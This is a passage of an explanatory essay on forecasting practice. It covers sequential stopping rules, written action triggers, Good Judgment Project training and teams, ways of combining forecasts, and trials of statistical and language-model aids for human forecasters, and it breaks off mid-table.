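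Suppose the firm wants to prepare for whichever of two equally likely candidates will succeed the prime minister. It can buy independent reports, each of which names the right candidate 75% of the time, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If one candidate is two reports ahead, the combined ratio is 9, which is not enough. At three ahead it is 27, and the firm stops buying. On average, the firm buys 5.6 reports, and it picks the wrong candidate 3.6% of the time. A firm that fixed the number of reports in advance would need 11 to be as accurate.

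The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) saves observations by stopping early when the reports agree. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The SPRT typically cuts the number by a factor of two to three, according to TU Berlin's course text *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*.

A 5% error rate is only a convention. If the firm knows what a right answer is worth, it can calculate where to stop. Suppose preparing for the right candidate is worth 100 and preparing for the wrong one is worth nothing:

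| Stop when one candidate leads by | Chance of being right | Average number of reports | Average gain if reports cost 5 | Average gain if reports cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 75% | 1.0 | 70 | 73 |
| 2 reports | 90% | 3.2 | 74 | 84 |
| 3 reports | 96% | 5.6 | 69 | 85 |
| 4 reports | 99% | 7.8 | 60 | 83 |

The firm should stop at a lead of two if each report costs 5, and at a lead of three if each costs 2. Cheaper evidence moves the stopping boundaries further apart and makes anyone who follows Bayes's rule better off.

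Someone who neglects earlier evidence can ruin themselves by buying reports, a problem Benjamin and colleagues call a *learning trap*. In their model, described earlier, a person who halves the weight of old beliefs at each update (an α of 0.5) can never get past 90% on reports this strong. If each report costs 5, this does little harm, because two matching reports at the start bring the person to 84%, which is sure enough to stop. If each costs 2, it is worth waiting until they are more than 90% sure. They wrongly expect to get there, so they keep buying reports indefinitely.

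When only one of the two boundaries is out of reach, the person will almost certainly end up choosing the option at the other boundary, whether or not it is right. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that introspection can work the same way. Someone choosing between two flats may already know the rents and floor plans, but keep thinking about which one they prefer without becoming any surer.

The trap is a theoretical result. At the laboratory average for α, 0.88, it hardly matters when reports are this strong, but it can still affect someone who relies on weak ones, and much political news is weak. A person who knew about the problem could refuse to buy evidence that would never settle the question, or collect several reports and treat them as one strong signal. They could also keep a list of the likelihood ratios and multiply all of them from the start, so that the earlier ones keep their full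 weight.

### Setting triggers in advance

A decision-maker can choose the thresholds before the news arrives and write down what will happen when the forecast crosses them. In January, the firm might write:

- We review the probability that the prime minister leaves by 31 December on the first working day of each month, and the day after any cabinet resignation.
- If it is above 30%, the finance director reserves the replacement work that day. The exception is when an event in the next two weeks could bring it back below 30% and the supplier will hold the price.
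- If it is below 10% and we have a reservation, we cancel it.
- Between 10% and 30%, we change nothing.
- These figures assume a loss of 100, a price of 30, a refund of 10, and a successor who would cancel our contract. If any of that changes, we recalculate first.
- This plan expires on 30 June.

Without the first four lines, the firm would have to argue about what counts as a serious risk in the week when everyone is most alarmed. A written trigger also makes excuses harder. Tetlock's experts could usually explain why a failed prediction did not count against their theory, and a manager who dislikes spending money can just as easily explain away a 40% forecast.

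Planning ahead might reduce the neglect of earlier evidence. Benjamin and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future experiments, that people who ask in advance how much they will know after each signal may stick closer to those answers when the signals arrive. They add that this might fail because people who are confident that they will update correctly have little reason to check.

A trigger is useless if there is nothing to do when it fires. *D Minus Months* (Regnier and Feldmeier, 2022) discusses General Eisenhower's decisions to postpone the Normandy landings because of the weather and, a day later, to launch them. It concentrates on the less familiar planning months earlier, which determined what forecasts and alternatives he would have. The firm likewise has to find a supplier of replacement work before it needs one.

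The argument against triggers is that they fix a response before anyone has seen the situation. Suppose the forecast jumps to 60% because a popular minister is about to take over, and she has promised to keep the firm's contract. Under the first four lines, the firm would spend 30 to avoid a loss it no longer faces. A trigger tied to a statistic can fail in the same way. If a firm plans to cut costs when unemployment passes 8%, and the statistics office adopts a broader definition that raises the figure from 7.5% to 8.5%, the trigger fires even though the economy has not changed.

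The Lucas critique is a similar objection that economists have long made to models in which people forecast by a fixed rule. A rule that fitted the old policy may fail under a new one, because the new policy changes how the numbers arise. Someone who understands the change can correct for it at once, but a fixed rule responds to new numbers just as it did under the old policy.

The fifth line of the plan is there for this reason, but it covers only the assumptions that the firm thought to list. Somebody must therefore be able to override the trigger, which lets people make excuses again. A reasonable compromise is to accept an override only if the person requesting it names a change in the costs, the loss or the link between the event and the loss. For example, the firm could accept "the successor will keep our contract" but not "this feels like another false alarm". Anyone who doubts the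 probability itself should raise that with the forecaster, who should not be the person whose budget pays the 30.

### How people read a revised forecast

A forecaster who revises well may still mislead people who expect the next revision to go the same way. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) cites experiments by Hohle and Teigen in which people expected this. In one, students read that a climate scientist had raised her probability of about 3°C of warming by 2100 from 60% to 70%, and they guessed that her next figure would be about 75%. Others read that she had lowered it from 80% to 70%, and they guessed about 62%. Only 16% of the answers left the latest figure unchanged.

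Most people still expected the trend to continue when the forecasts came from a computer model, so they were probably not just reasoning that scientists revise too cautiously. In another experiment, 61% thought the most worried villagers would be those whose landslide risk had just risen from low to moderate. Only 28% chose those whose risk had fallen from high to moderate, although the current risk was the same.

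A forecaster who expects their next forecast to be 75% on average should already be forecasting 75%, so the latest forecast is normally the best guess of the next one. One exception is the average forecast of a group of economists, which tends to keep moving in the same direction because it reacts too slowly to news. Another is a forecast that an event will happen by a deadline, which will probably keep falling while the event does not happen. The students had almost no information about why the scientist had changed her mind, so they could not tell whether one of these exceptions applied.

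Forecasters also worry that revising a forecast will make people trust them less, which can tempt them to leave it alone. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned on a Wednesday of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration.

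Burgeno and Joslyn compared how inconsistency and error affect trust in a forecast. In their first experiment, 363 students used two successive snow forecasts to decide whether schools should close, then rated their trust on a six-point scale after learning how much snow fell. Average trust was 3.21 when the two forecasts agreed and 3.07 when they differed. Trust averaged 3.35 when the second forecast was right and 2.93 when it was wrong, so being wrong reduced trust about three times as much as changing the forecast. The comparison is inexact because the errors were slightly larger than the revisions and always made the forecast point to the wrong decision.

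The small loss of trust from revising disappeared when the forecasts were more realistic. For *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) had 398 students work through 130 pairs of forecasts based on a real storm. Errors still reduced trust, but trust was slightly higher after larger revisions, perhaps because the changes alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more careful.

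Half of these students also saw the probability of six inches of snow or more. Students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving it open in that much snow, so the action threshold was 2/6, or 33%. The students who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, but both differences were small. Average trust was 3.99 with the probability and 3.82 without it.

Admitting uncertainty at the start can also soften the effect of a later revision. In December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns told 2,165 people in Britain about an invented COVID-19 vaccine for *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Some saw a single figure for its effectiveness or safety, and others saw the same figure with a range. The range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The researchers then announced a revised figure at the bad end of the range. Among people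 given effectiveness figures, those who had seen the range were now more willing to have the vaccine than those who had not. The safety result also favoured the range but could have been due to chance, and the range did little to protect people's ratings of the vaccine itself.

In a randomised trial, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people trusted a government representative equally whether the representative's vaccine announcement was confident or admitted uncertainty. After they read conflicting information, trust fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement.

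These experiments used invented tasks and students or online volunteers, and none of them followed an audience through months of revisions to a political forecast. They still give a forecaster little reason to hold back a justified change. They also suggest what to put beside the new number: the old one, the reason for the change, how the forecast could move next, and whether anyone needs to act. In July, the firm's forecaster might write:

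"The chance that the prime minister leaves by 31 December is now 22%, down from 40% in January, because half the year has passed without important news. It will probably keep falling, but another coalition threat would raise it to about 47%. The reservation is worth keeping unless the chance drops below 10%."

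## Teaching the practice and running it in a team

An organisation that wants better forecasts can train its staff, let them work together and combine their probability estimates. The Good Judgment Project tested all three.

The training took less than an hour at the start of each season. The first version had two alternative lessons. The probability lesson covered comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, statistical models and predictable biases such as overconfidence. In the prime minister example, a trainee might count past exits to get 18%, find an expert panel's estimate of 30%, and start from the average, 24%. The scenario lesson taught people to question their assumptions, imagine best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities added up.

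The project merged the two lessons in the second year. It had taught the basic principles of updating from the start, but in the third year it gave updating its own heading. That year it also added advice on finding information, reviewing old forecasts and choosing questions, as well as a lesson on politics that covered powerful people, institutional rules, other perspectives and unlikely shocks. In the fourth year, it changed the advice on choosing questions to advice on how much effort each question deserved.

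### What the training achieved

These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better, of the randomly assigned groups, counting only people who answered more than 30 questions:

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 (probability lesson) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The scenario lesson did about as well in the first season, with an improvement of 11%. Correcting a 14-point error would gain a forecaster 0.04 on average. Some of the improvement from training may have come from changes in how people updated, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that training helped.

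Experience without training did not help. In the second season, untrained people who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers.

Mellers and colleagues report that only 7% of people dropped out in the first season and 3% in the second. But the table also omits people who stayed and answered too few questions. Groups began the first season with about 177 people on average, and the comparison includes 152 untrained people but only 119 who took the probability lesson. If the training put off people who would have scored badly, it would look more effective than it was. Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit when they kept nearly everyone in the analysis, so these omissions are unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

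Whether the training would work in an ordinary office is less certain. The volunteers had signed up to forecast and could choose their questions. Employees whose manager sends them on a course may pay less attention, and they rarely see a score afterwards. A small organisation can't easily test this itself, because individual scores varied so much that it would need roughly 70 trained and 70 untrained people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.04.

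### Which lessons went with accuracy

In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used. Explanations that cited comparison classes had an average score of 0.17. AI Impacts notes that the next-best lesson averaged 0.26. Explanations with no box ticked averaged 0.37. The political lessons, taken together, had no detectable link with accuracy.

The lesson on updating didn't either, averaging 0.44. This is weak evidence against updating, because people may tick that box when events have already shown their earlier forecast to be wrong. The lesson on reviewing past forecasts had the worst score, 1.04, and the researchers suspect that people mostly hold such reviews after a failure. The good result for comparison classes has the same problem, since people may use them most on questions with plenty of past cases, where the answer is easier to forecast.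 The project randomised the whole course, not its separate parts, so nobody knows which part an organisation could safely drop.

### What teams added

The project's teams had up to 25 randomly assigned members, who talked on a website. These are the first season's Brier scores for team members and for people working alone, with or without sight of the crowd's forecasts, on questions open for at least a month. "Trained" means the probability lesson:

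| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw the crowd, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw the crowd, trained | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Untrained teams did only 0.02 better than untrained individuals in the first week but 0.09 better in the last. One would expect the gap to widen this way if team members were sharing news. In the second season, though, untrained teams were already 0.08 ahead in the first week, and training added little to teams' performance. Over the two seasons, teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

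Team members shared articles, explained their reasoning and encouraged one another. People who commented more were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2, but keen forecasters probably comment more anyway. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, which analysed the teams' conversations, found that the more cooperative teams did better, as did those that reasoned explicitly in probabilities.

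Teams also had extra training in constructive criticism and in holding each other to high standards of evidence. The experiment therefore tested teamwork and training together, so grouping five colleagues without that training may not have the same effect.

A good team can still do badly on a single question. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

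### A dispute about the results

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two seasons with a statistical model designed to separate ability from other influences on a score, such as forecasters' choices of which questions to answer and when. Once the model accounted for such choices, the benefits of teams and training shrank, mostly disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

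Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing which questions to answer, and when, is part of a forecaster's skill. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. In a simpler check, the original study had found that the benefits of teams and training remained after it accounted for when people first forecast and how often they revised.

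The original results are more relevant to an organisation whose staff choose what to forecast and when. If a manager gives everyone the same questions at the same time, the gains that Hauenstein and colleagues attribute to choice and timing would not carry over. Until someone runs the proposed experiment, an organisation that assigns questions this way should treat 10% as an optimistic estimate.

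### Keeping a group's forecast current

Averaging several people's forecasts cancels some of their individual errors, but it also keeps outdated forecasts in the result. Suppose four colleagues forecast whether the prime minister will leave by 31 December. After the coalition threat in January, one enters 40%. If the daily risk of departure stays constant and there is no further news, the second enters 32% on 1 April, the third 22.5% on 1 July and the fourth 12% on 1 October. Each forecast was right when entered, but the plain average on 1 October is 27%, more than twice the correct 12%. That error worsens the expected score by 0.04 a day, about as much as the training improved it.

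The project gave recent forecasts more weight. If a forecast's weight halves every 30 days, the four weights on 1 October are about 0.002, 0.015, 0.12 and 1. The weighted average is 13%, but it depends almost entirely on one person's forecast. A slower decay would draw on more people's judgement but would also give outdated forecasts more weight.

Weighting forecasts by age can't help in the hours after major news, when yesterday's forecasts are recent but already out of date. The group then has to ask everyone to forecast again. Confirmations are useful then too, because a forecaster who re-enters 12% shows the coordinator that the number is still current.

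The project also gave more weight to people with good records. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* explains that the weights depended on past accuracy and behaviour. Measuring accuracy reliably takes a lot of data. Forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, but they typically answered about 60 questions a year. With ten questions, the correlation would be only about 0.24 by the standard formula for shortening a test, so a small team should start with equal weights.

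Finally, the project *extremised* the average, which means pushing it away from 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each has a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Each says 70%, and so does their average. Someone with both pieces would multiply the ratios and say 84%. Squaring the odds of the average gives the same answer:

new odds = (0.70 / 0.30)² = 5.4, or 84%

If both people had read the same report, a combined forecast of 70% would need no adjustment. Teams that share their information therefore need less extremising than strangers do.

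The adjustment can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. If two people start at 18% and each has separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, both say 40%. Combining their evidence gives 66%, but squaring the odds of their 40% average lowers the forecast to 31%. AI Impacts reports that extremising is controversial, and that one expert thought its success in the tournament was a fluke. A small organisation should leave it out unless its own past averages have been too cautious.

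### Polls and markets

In a prediction market, by contrast, a trader who notices that a price is out of date can profit by correcting it, so a stale forecast can change even when most traders aren't paying attention.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets with *prediction polls*, in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. More than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to one method or the other, forecast 261 events over two seasons. The market was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people who had performed better in the past, and recalibrated the result. The team polls' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

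The winning poll used teamwork and three statistical adjustments, so the result does not show that asking for probabilities is better in itself. Markets and polls also seem to capture different information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone.

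Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowd prediction systems* that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of less accurate ones. For a handful of colleagues, a poll is more practical than a prediction market, since a market with five traders may go days without a trade.

### Bias, information and noise

Training and teamwork could improve forecasts by reducing *bias*, such as consistently overestimating risks, or by adding *information*, meaning evidence that helps distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. They could also reduce *noise*, the variation in people's forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to estimate the contribution of each.

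Most of the improvement came from less noise, according to a summary of the paper in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*. Training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also added information when the answer was close and reduced bias when it was further off.

The result for training is surprising because the course was largely about biases. One possible explanation is that people who look up a base rate start from similar numbers instead of scattered guesses. But nobody can observe noise directly, so the split depends on the model's assumptions.

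A small calculation shows why the distinction matters to a team. Suppose everyone's forecasts are 5 points too high on average and also vary randomly by about 10 points. The expected penalty for one person's error is:

2 × (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.025

Averaging the forecasts of four people with independent noise halves the random error to 5 points and cuts the penalty to 0.010. The penalty can't fall below 0.005 however many people join, because they all share the same bias. Consistent with this, Satopää and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If a team has counted the wrong reference class, adding forecasters who use the same count won't help, so the team needs someone to challenge the count.

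### A weekly routine

The following routine would suit five people with about ten open questions. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Everyone takes an hour's training in base rates, averaging and updating | Randomised experiments with volunteers |
| Monday | A coordinator lists new evidence, approaching deadlines and questions that need a time adjustment | Judgement |
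| Monday | Each person privately enters a probability and a reason for every question, even if nothing has changed | Judgement |
| Tuesday | The team spends 30 minutes on the questions where members disagree most, sharing sources and challenging reasons | Randomised experiments support teamwork; the format is judgement |
| Tuesday | Everyone revises or confirms privately, and the coordinator averages that week's numbers | Tournament data support averaging and favouring recent forecasts; the weekly cut-off is judgement |
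| Tuesday | The coordinator compares the result with any action threshold | Judgement |
| Every three months | The team scores resolved questions and reviews its largest errors | Judgement, with limited evidence that feedback helps |

Team members enter their forecasts privately before the discussion so that the most senior person's number doesn't become everyone's starting point. After major news, the coordinator should ask for new forecasts the same day instead of waiting for Monday.

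### Time, reputation and slow questions

The routine takes each person about an hour a week. The project's volunteers spent about four hours, and an employer may not allow even one. The best way to save time is to ask fewer questions, first dropping those whose answers would not change any decision. Tetlock also advises skipping questions that a simple rule can answer and those that nobody can forecast, according to AI Impacts' summary.

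Changing a forecast can be awkward at work. An analyst who goes from 18% to 40% and back to 22% may look indecisive beside a colleague who said 20% in January and never revisited it. The experiments on public trust suggest that revising does little harm, but they did not involve managers deciding on promotions. The project's leader boards showed each forecaster only the top 10% and their own score, which spared everyone else public embarrassment. An organisation could likewise publish the team's forecast with its reasons, keep individual numbers private, and judge people on scores over many questions.

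Some questions take years to resolve, so feedback comes too late to be useful. Teams can add shorter questions that bear on the long one. For example, a team forecasting whether a government will survive for three years could also forecast whether it will pass this autumn's budget. Tetlock has proposed grouping questions this way, but forecasting the short questions well may require different skills from forecasting the long one.

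Atanasov and Himmelstein describe another remedy, which is to score people against the group's forecast until the answer is known. If the group says 25%, someone at 30% gets a provisional penalty of 0.005 and someone at 60% gets 0.245. This can help identify good forecasters early, but the person at 60% may have noticed something everyone else missed. If provisional scores affect pay or status, people will have a reason to copy the group, and the team will lose the independent judgements that make averaging useful.

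## Decision-support tools for people who forecast

Much of a forecaster's routine is counting, arithmetic and remembering to revisit forecasts, and software can help with all of it. For the prime minister question, a tool could count past exits, store the first forecast with its reasons, calculate the effect of the coalition threat and lower the probability as the year passes. Systems that do most of this already exist, but researchers have mostly tested them as whole packages, so there is little evidence on what any single function adds.

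### From past cases to a forecasting record

With Human Forest, each forecaster defines a reference class of past cases and sees its historical rate, and the method combines the estimates from a group of forecasters. Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues (2022) compared it with a machine-learning method in *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction*. According to Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, people who used Human Forest outperformed statistical models. Measuring how much the tool helped them would require a comparison with similar people who didn't have it.

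Getting the data is still laborious. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, describes one builder who worked out how websites served their data and copied it into a private database. Others had their bots take screenshots of reference pages. When a crowd forecast was available, one builder skipped the counting and told the bot to start from that forecast. This saves work, but a crowd forecast already reflects the news, so the tool should not adjust for the same news again.

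Forecasting platforms commonly record reasons as well as probabilities. SAGE, built for a US government competition, had a text box for reasons and gave more weight to people who wrote longer ones with more sources and numbers (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023). But a tool that gets people to write more will not necessarily make them more accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 newcomers to the Good Judgment Project who had received training with 199 who had not. The trained people wrote longer reasons but were not reliably more accurate in this sample.

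The CIA program that Zlotnick described asked analysts for likelihood ratios, but the CIA's tests did not establish that this improved accuracy. Giving similar instructions to language models has not helped much. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), prompts telling models to start with a base rate made no measurable difference, and a prompt about odds ratios seemed to make forecasts worse. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) also found no systematic gain from asking models to use a reference class.

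A version of Human Forest adjusts for time. According to Pandemic PACT's grant summary, *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials*, it uses *survival analysis*, a set of methods for estimating how long something takes when some cases have not finished. A prime minister still in office after 14 months, for example, would count as 14 months at risk with no exit, instead of being left out. A tool can use the resulting rates to calculate the chance of an event in whatever time remains.

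SAGE dealt with stale forecasts in two ways. Its formula for combining people's forecasts kept only the most recent 40% on each question and gave the older ones among them less weight. SAGE also paid people $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts, three of which had to update earlier ones if possible. The trial did not measure the separate effect of either rule.

Alerts are simple to build. Metaculus can notify users when the crowd's forecast on a question changes, and a spreadsheet can compare a forecast with an action threshold. None of the trials below tested whether alerts lead to better decisions. Metaculus also shows users their calibration curves, and a spreadsheet can calculate movement. The Good Judgment Project's experience with regular scores suggests that such feedback may do little for veteran forecasters.

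### A worksheet that disappointed

Intelligence agencies have long recommended a more elaborate aid called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

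Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). They gave a probability task to analysts who had recently learned the method and to colleagues who had not. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

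The grid's design may explain part of the disappointment. It records only whether evidence is consistent with each outcome, but an update depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one outcome than the other. A threat from a coalition partner is consistent with the prime minister either falling or surviving, so it would get the same mark in both columns even though its likelihood ratio is 3. The grid also has no obvious place for a base rate.

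### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The largest trial of a forecasting tool ran from April to November 2019 in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA held to test whether statistical models could improve on a crowd's forecasts. The 398 questions covered subjects such as elections, disease, oil prices and armed conflict. The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks.

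The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of SAGE. The first showed charts of historical data. The second added a forecast from an *ARIMA* model, a standard statistical method that extends a series using its own past values and errors. The third also let people change the model's settings and adjust its forecast. Charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. A separate team ran a control group of 538 people on a plainer platform without charts or model forecasts.

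The scores below are standardised for each question, so 0 is average and lower is better. A quarter of the scores in each group were better than the figure in the last column:

| What people saw | People | Average score | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain platform | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Historical data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Data and a model forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Data, a model forecast and adjustable settings | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

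On average, none of the three versions beat the plain platform. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones, because the best quarter of scores was better with a model than without. They may be right, but the wider spread of scores among people who saw the model forecast could also explain this result. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.96 on the plain platform. A wider spread makes the best scores better and the worst scores worse, even if skill doesn't affect who benefits.

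People rarely used the adjustable settings. The researchers had added them because earlier studies found that people resist a computer's advice less when they can modify it.

The system did better as a whole. Its best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.307, 10% lower than the control group's best of 0.340. But the system had an advantage because it used both groups' forecasts, and so drew on about twice as many people.

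The researchers reran the data to find the sources of the 0.033 gain. Applying SAGE's combining formula to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the figure to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts to the average supplied the last 3%. SAGE's forecasters had seen model forecasts, but adding them also increased the number of forecasters, so the trial can't show how much of the 10% gain came from the models.

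A narrower analysis used only questions covered by the strongest model. The combined forecasts of people who had seen a model forecast scored 6% better than those of people who hadn't. Including a model's forecast directly in the average improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant by itself.

Software may be more useful for covering extra questions than for improving a forecast that many people have already contributed to. When the researchers removed forecasters at random, accuracy fell less if the combined forecast included a model. SAGE's best formula gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a good data series and four on others, including those about leaders resigning. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that the prime minister will leave, and every person estimates 40%. The combined forecast is (4 × 20 + 2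 × 40) / 6, or 27%, with two people and 37% with 20 people.

A half-hour lesson on probability and when to trust the models also made people more accurate, by 0.56 standard deviations compared with people who read popular articles about forecasting. That is a large effect for so short a lesson, and a reason to teach people how to use a new tool when they get it.

Bad data caused most of the models' worst forecasts. Some official sources revised their past figures, and other series had technical faults that were hard to spot. The researchers had spent their early effort on choosing between models, and later decided they should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully.

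### Language-model assistants

A language model can both discuss a question with a forecaster and give its own estimate. In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues tested two assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The 991 participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar's value in roubles.

One assistant was told to behave like a superforecaster, starting from reference classes and base rates, and the other was told to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group got an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

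People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the bad assistant had errors 28% smaller, a difference that could have been due to chance. Each assistant's users did better on three of the six questions. Without the question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one.

None of the other trials comes closer to testing base-rate advice, but this one is still not a close test. The two sets of instructions differed in confidence as well as in base rates, and there were only six questions, too few to keep one from changing the result. Because the control group also had a chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how much either assistant would help someone working alone. Participants forecast only once, so the experiment did not test updating.

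It does offer some evidence on *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have seen. When the researchers asked the bad assistant for its own forecast of migrant arrivals, the answer was 471% too high. People who used that assistant did about as well on the question as the control group, so they can't have been copying such figures wholesale. Smaller errors would be harder to notice, though.

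More recent evidence suggests that people differ greatly in what they do with an assistant. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study in which 26 teams of three forecast questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Fourteen teams had a language model and twelve did not. Ming then sorted the people with a model into three groups by how they had used it. On the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, the average Brier scores were:

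| Forecasts | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.29 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.21 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.63 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.08 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.11 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 0.07 |

The best group's result is striking, but Ming identified the groups afterwards. Members of a team also influence one another, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent results would. The people who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and might have done well without it. They were slightly less accurate than the market, despite the paper's statement that they matched or exceeded it.

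It is fairer to compare everyone who had a model with everyone who didn't. People with a model averaged 0.27 across the three groups, barely better than the 0.29 for people without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than if they had said 50% every time. There were few of them, but their result gives designers a reason not to assume that a person reviewing a machine's answer will improve it.

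### Showing the machine's figure or keeping it separate

In most of these trials, a person sees the machine's forecast and then decides what to do. Alternatively, the person and the machine can forecast separately, so that neither influences the other, and a rule can combine the results.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on ten sets of yes-or-no decisions, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In the separate design, the answer stands if the person's and the machine's answers match. If they differ, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In all ten sets, this was more accurate than showing people the machine's advice, and the overall difference was about 4 percentage points.

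The reason lies in the cases where the person and the machine disagreed. In a typical 100 cases, the machine was right and the person wrong in 21, and the reverse was true in 13. When the machine contradicted them, people accepted its correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time, so they were right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements. The second person sided with the machine in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, and so was right in 21 of the 34.

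Relying too much on the machine was therefore the smaller problem here. People deferred to it in a fifth of the cases where they should have kept their own judgment, but failed to defer in two-thirds of the cases where they should have. On these averages, someone who always deferred to the machine would also have been right in 21 of the 34, without needing a second person.

None of those ten sets involved geopolitics, but an earlier paper from the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), included two sets of forecasting questions, one from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and one from ForecastBench, a set of questions for comparing people and AI. The separate design beat a majority vote of three people on both sets, and it needed 28% fewer human decisions on the competition's questions. It did not beat the machine alone on either set.

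The expected result follows from simple arithmetic. If each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the separate design is right in:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 83% of cases

Three people voting would be right in 78% of cases, so the separate design should beat both the people and the machine. In practice it did not beat the machine, partly because people and machines tended to make the same mistakes.

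A yes-or-no rule also loses information that a forecaster needs. If a person's forecast is an 18% chance that the prime minister leaves and the machine's is 40%, the rule would count them as agreeing because both are below 50%. But the firm that should buy protection above 30% would buy it based on the machine's forecast and not based on the person's. A forecasting tool should therefore combine the probabilities themselves.

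How to weight them depends on how accurate each is and how much their errors overlap. Suppose a machine's forecasts are typically 10 percentage points from the right probability and a person's are 15 points away, with neither too high or too low on average:

| Correlation between their errors | Error of a plain average | Error with the best weights | Best weight on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 points | 8.3 points | 31% |
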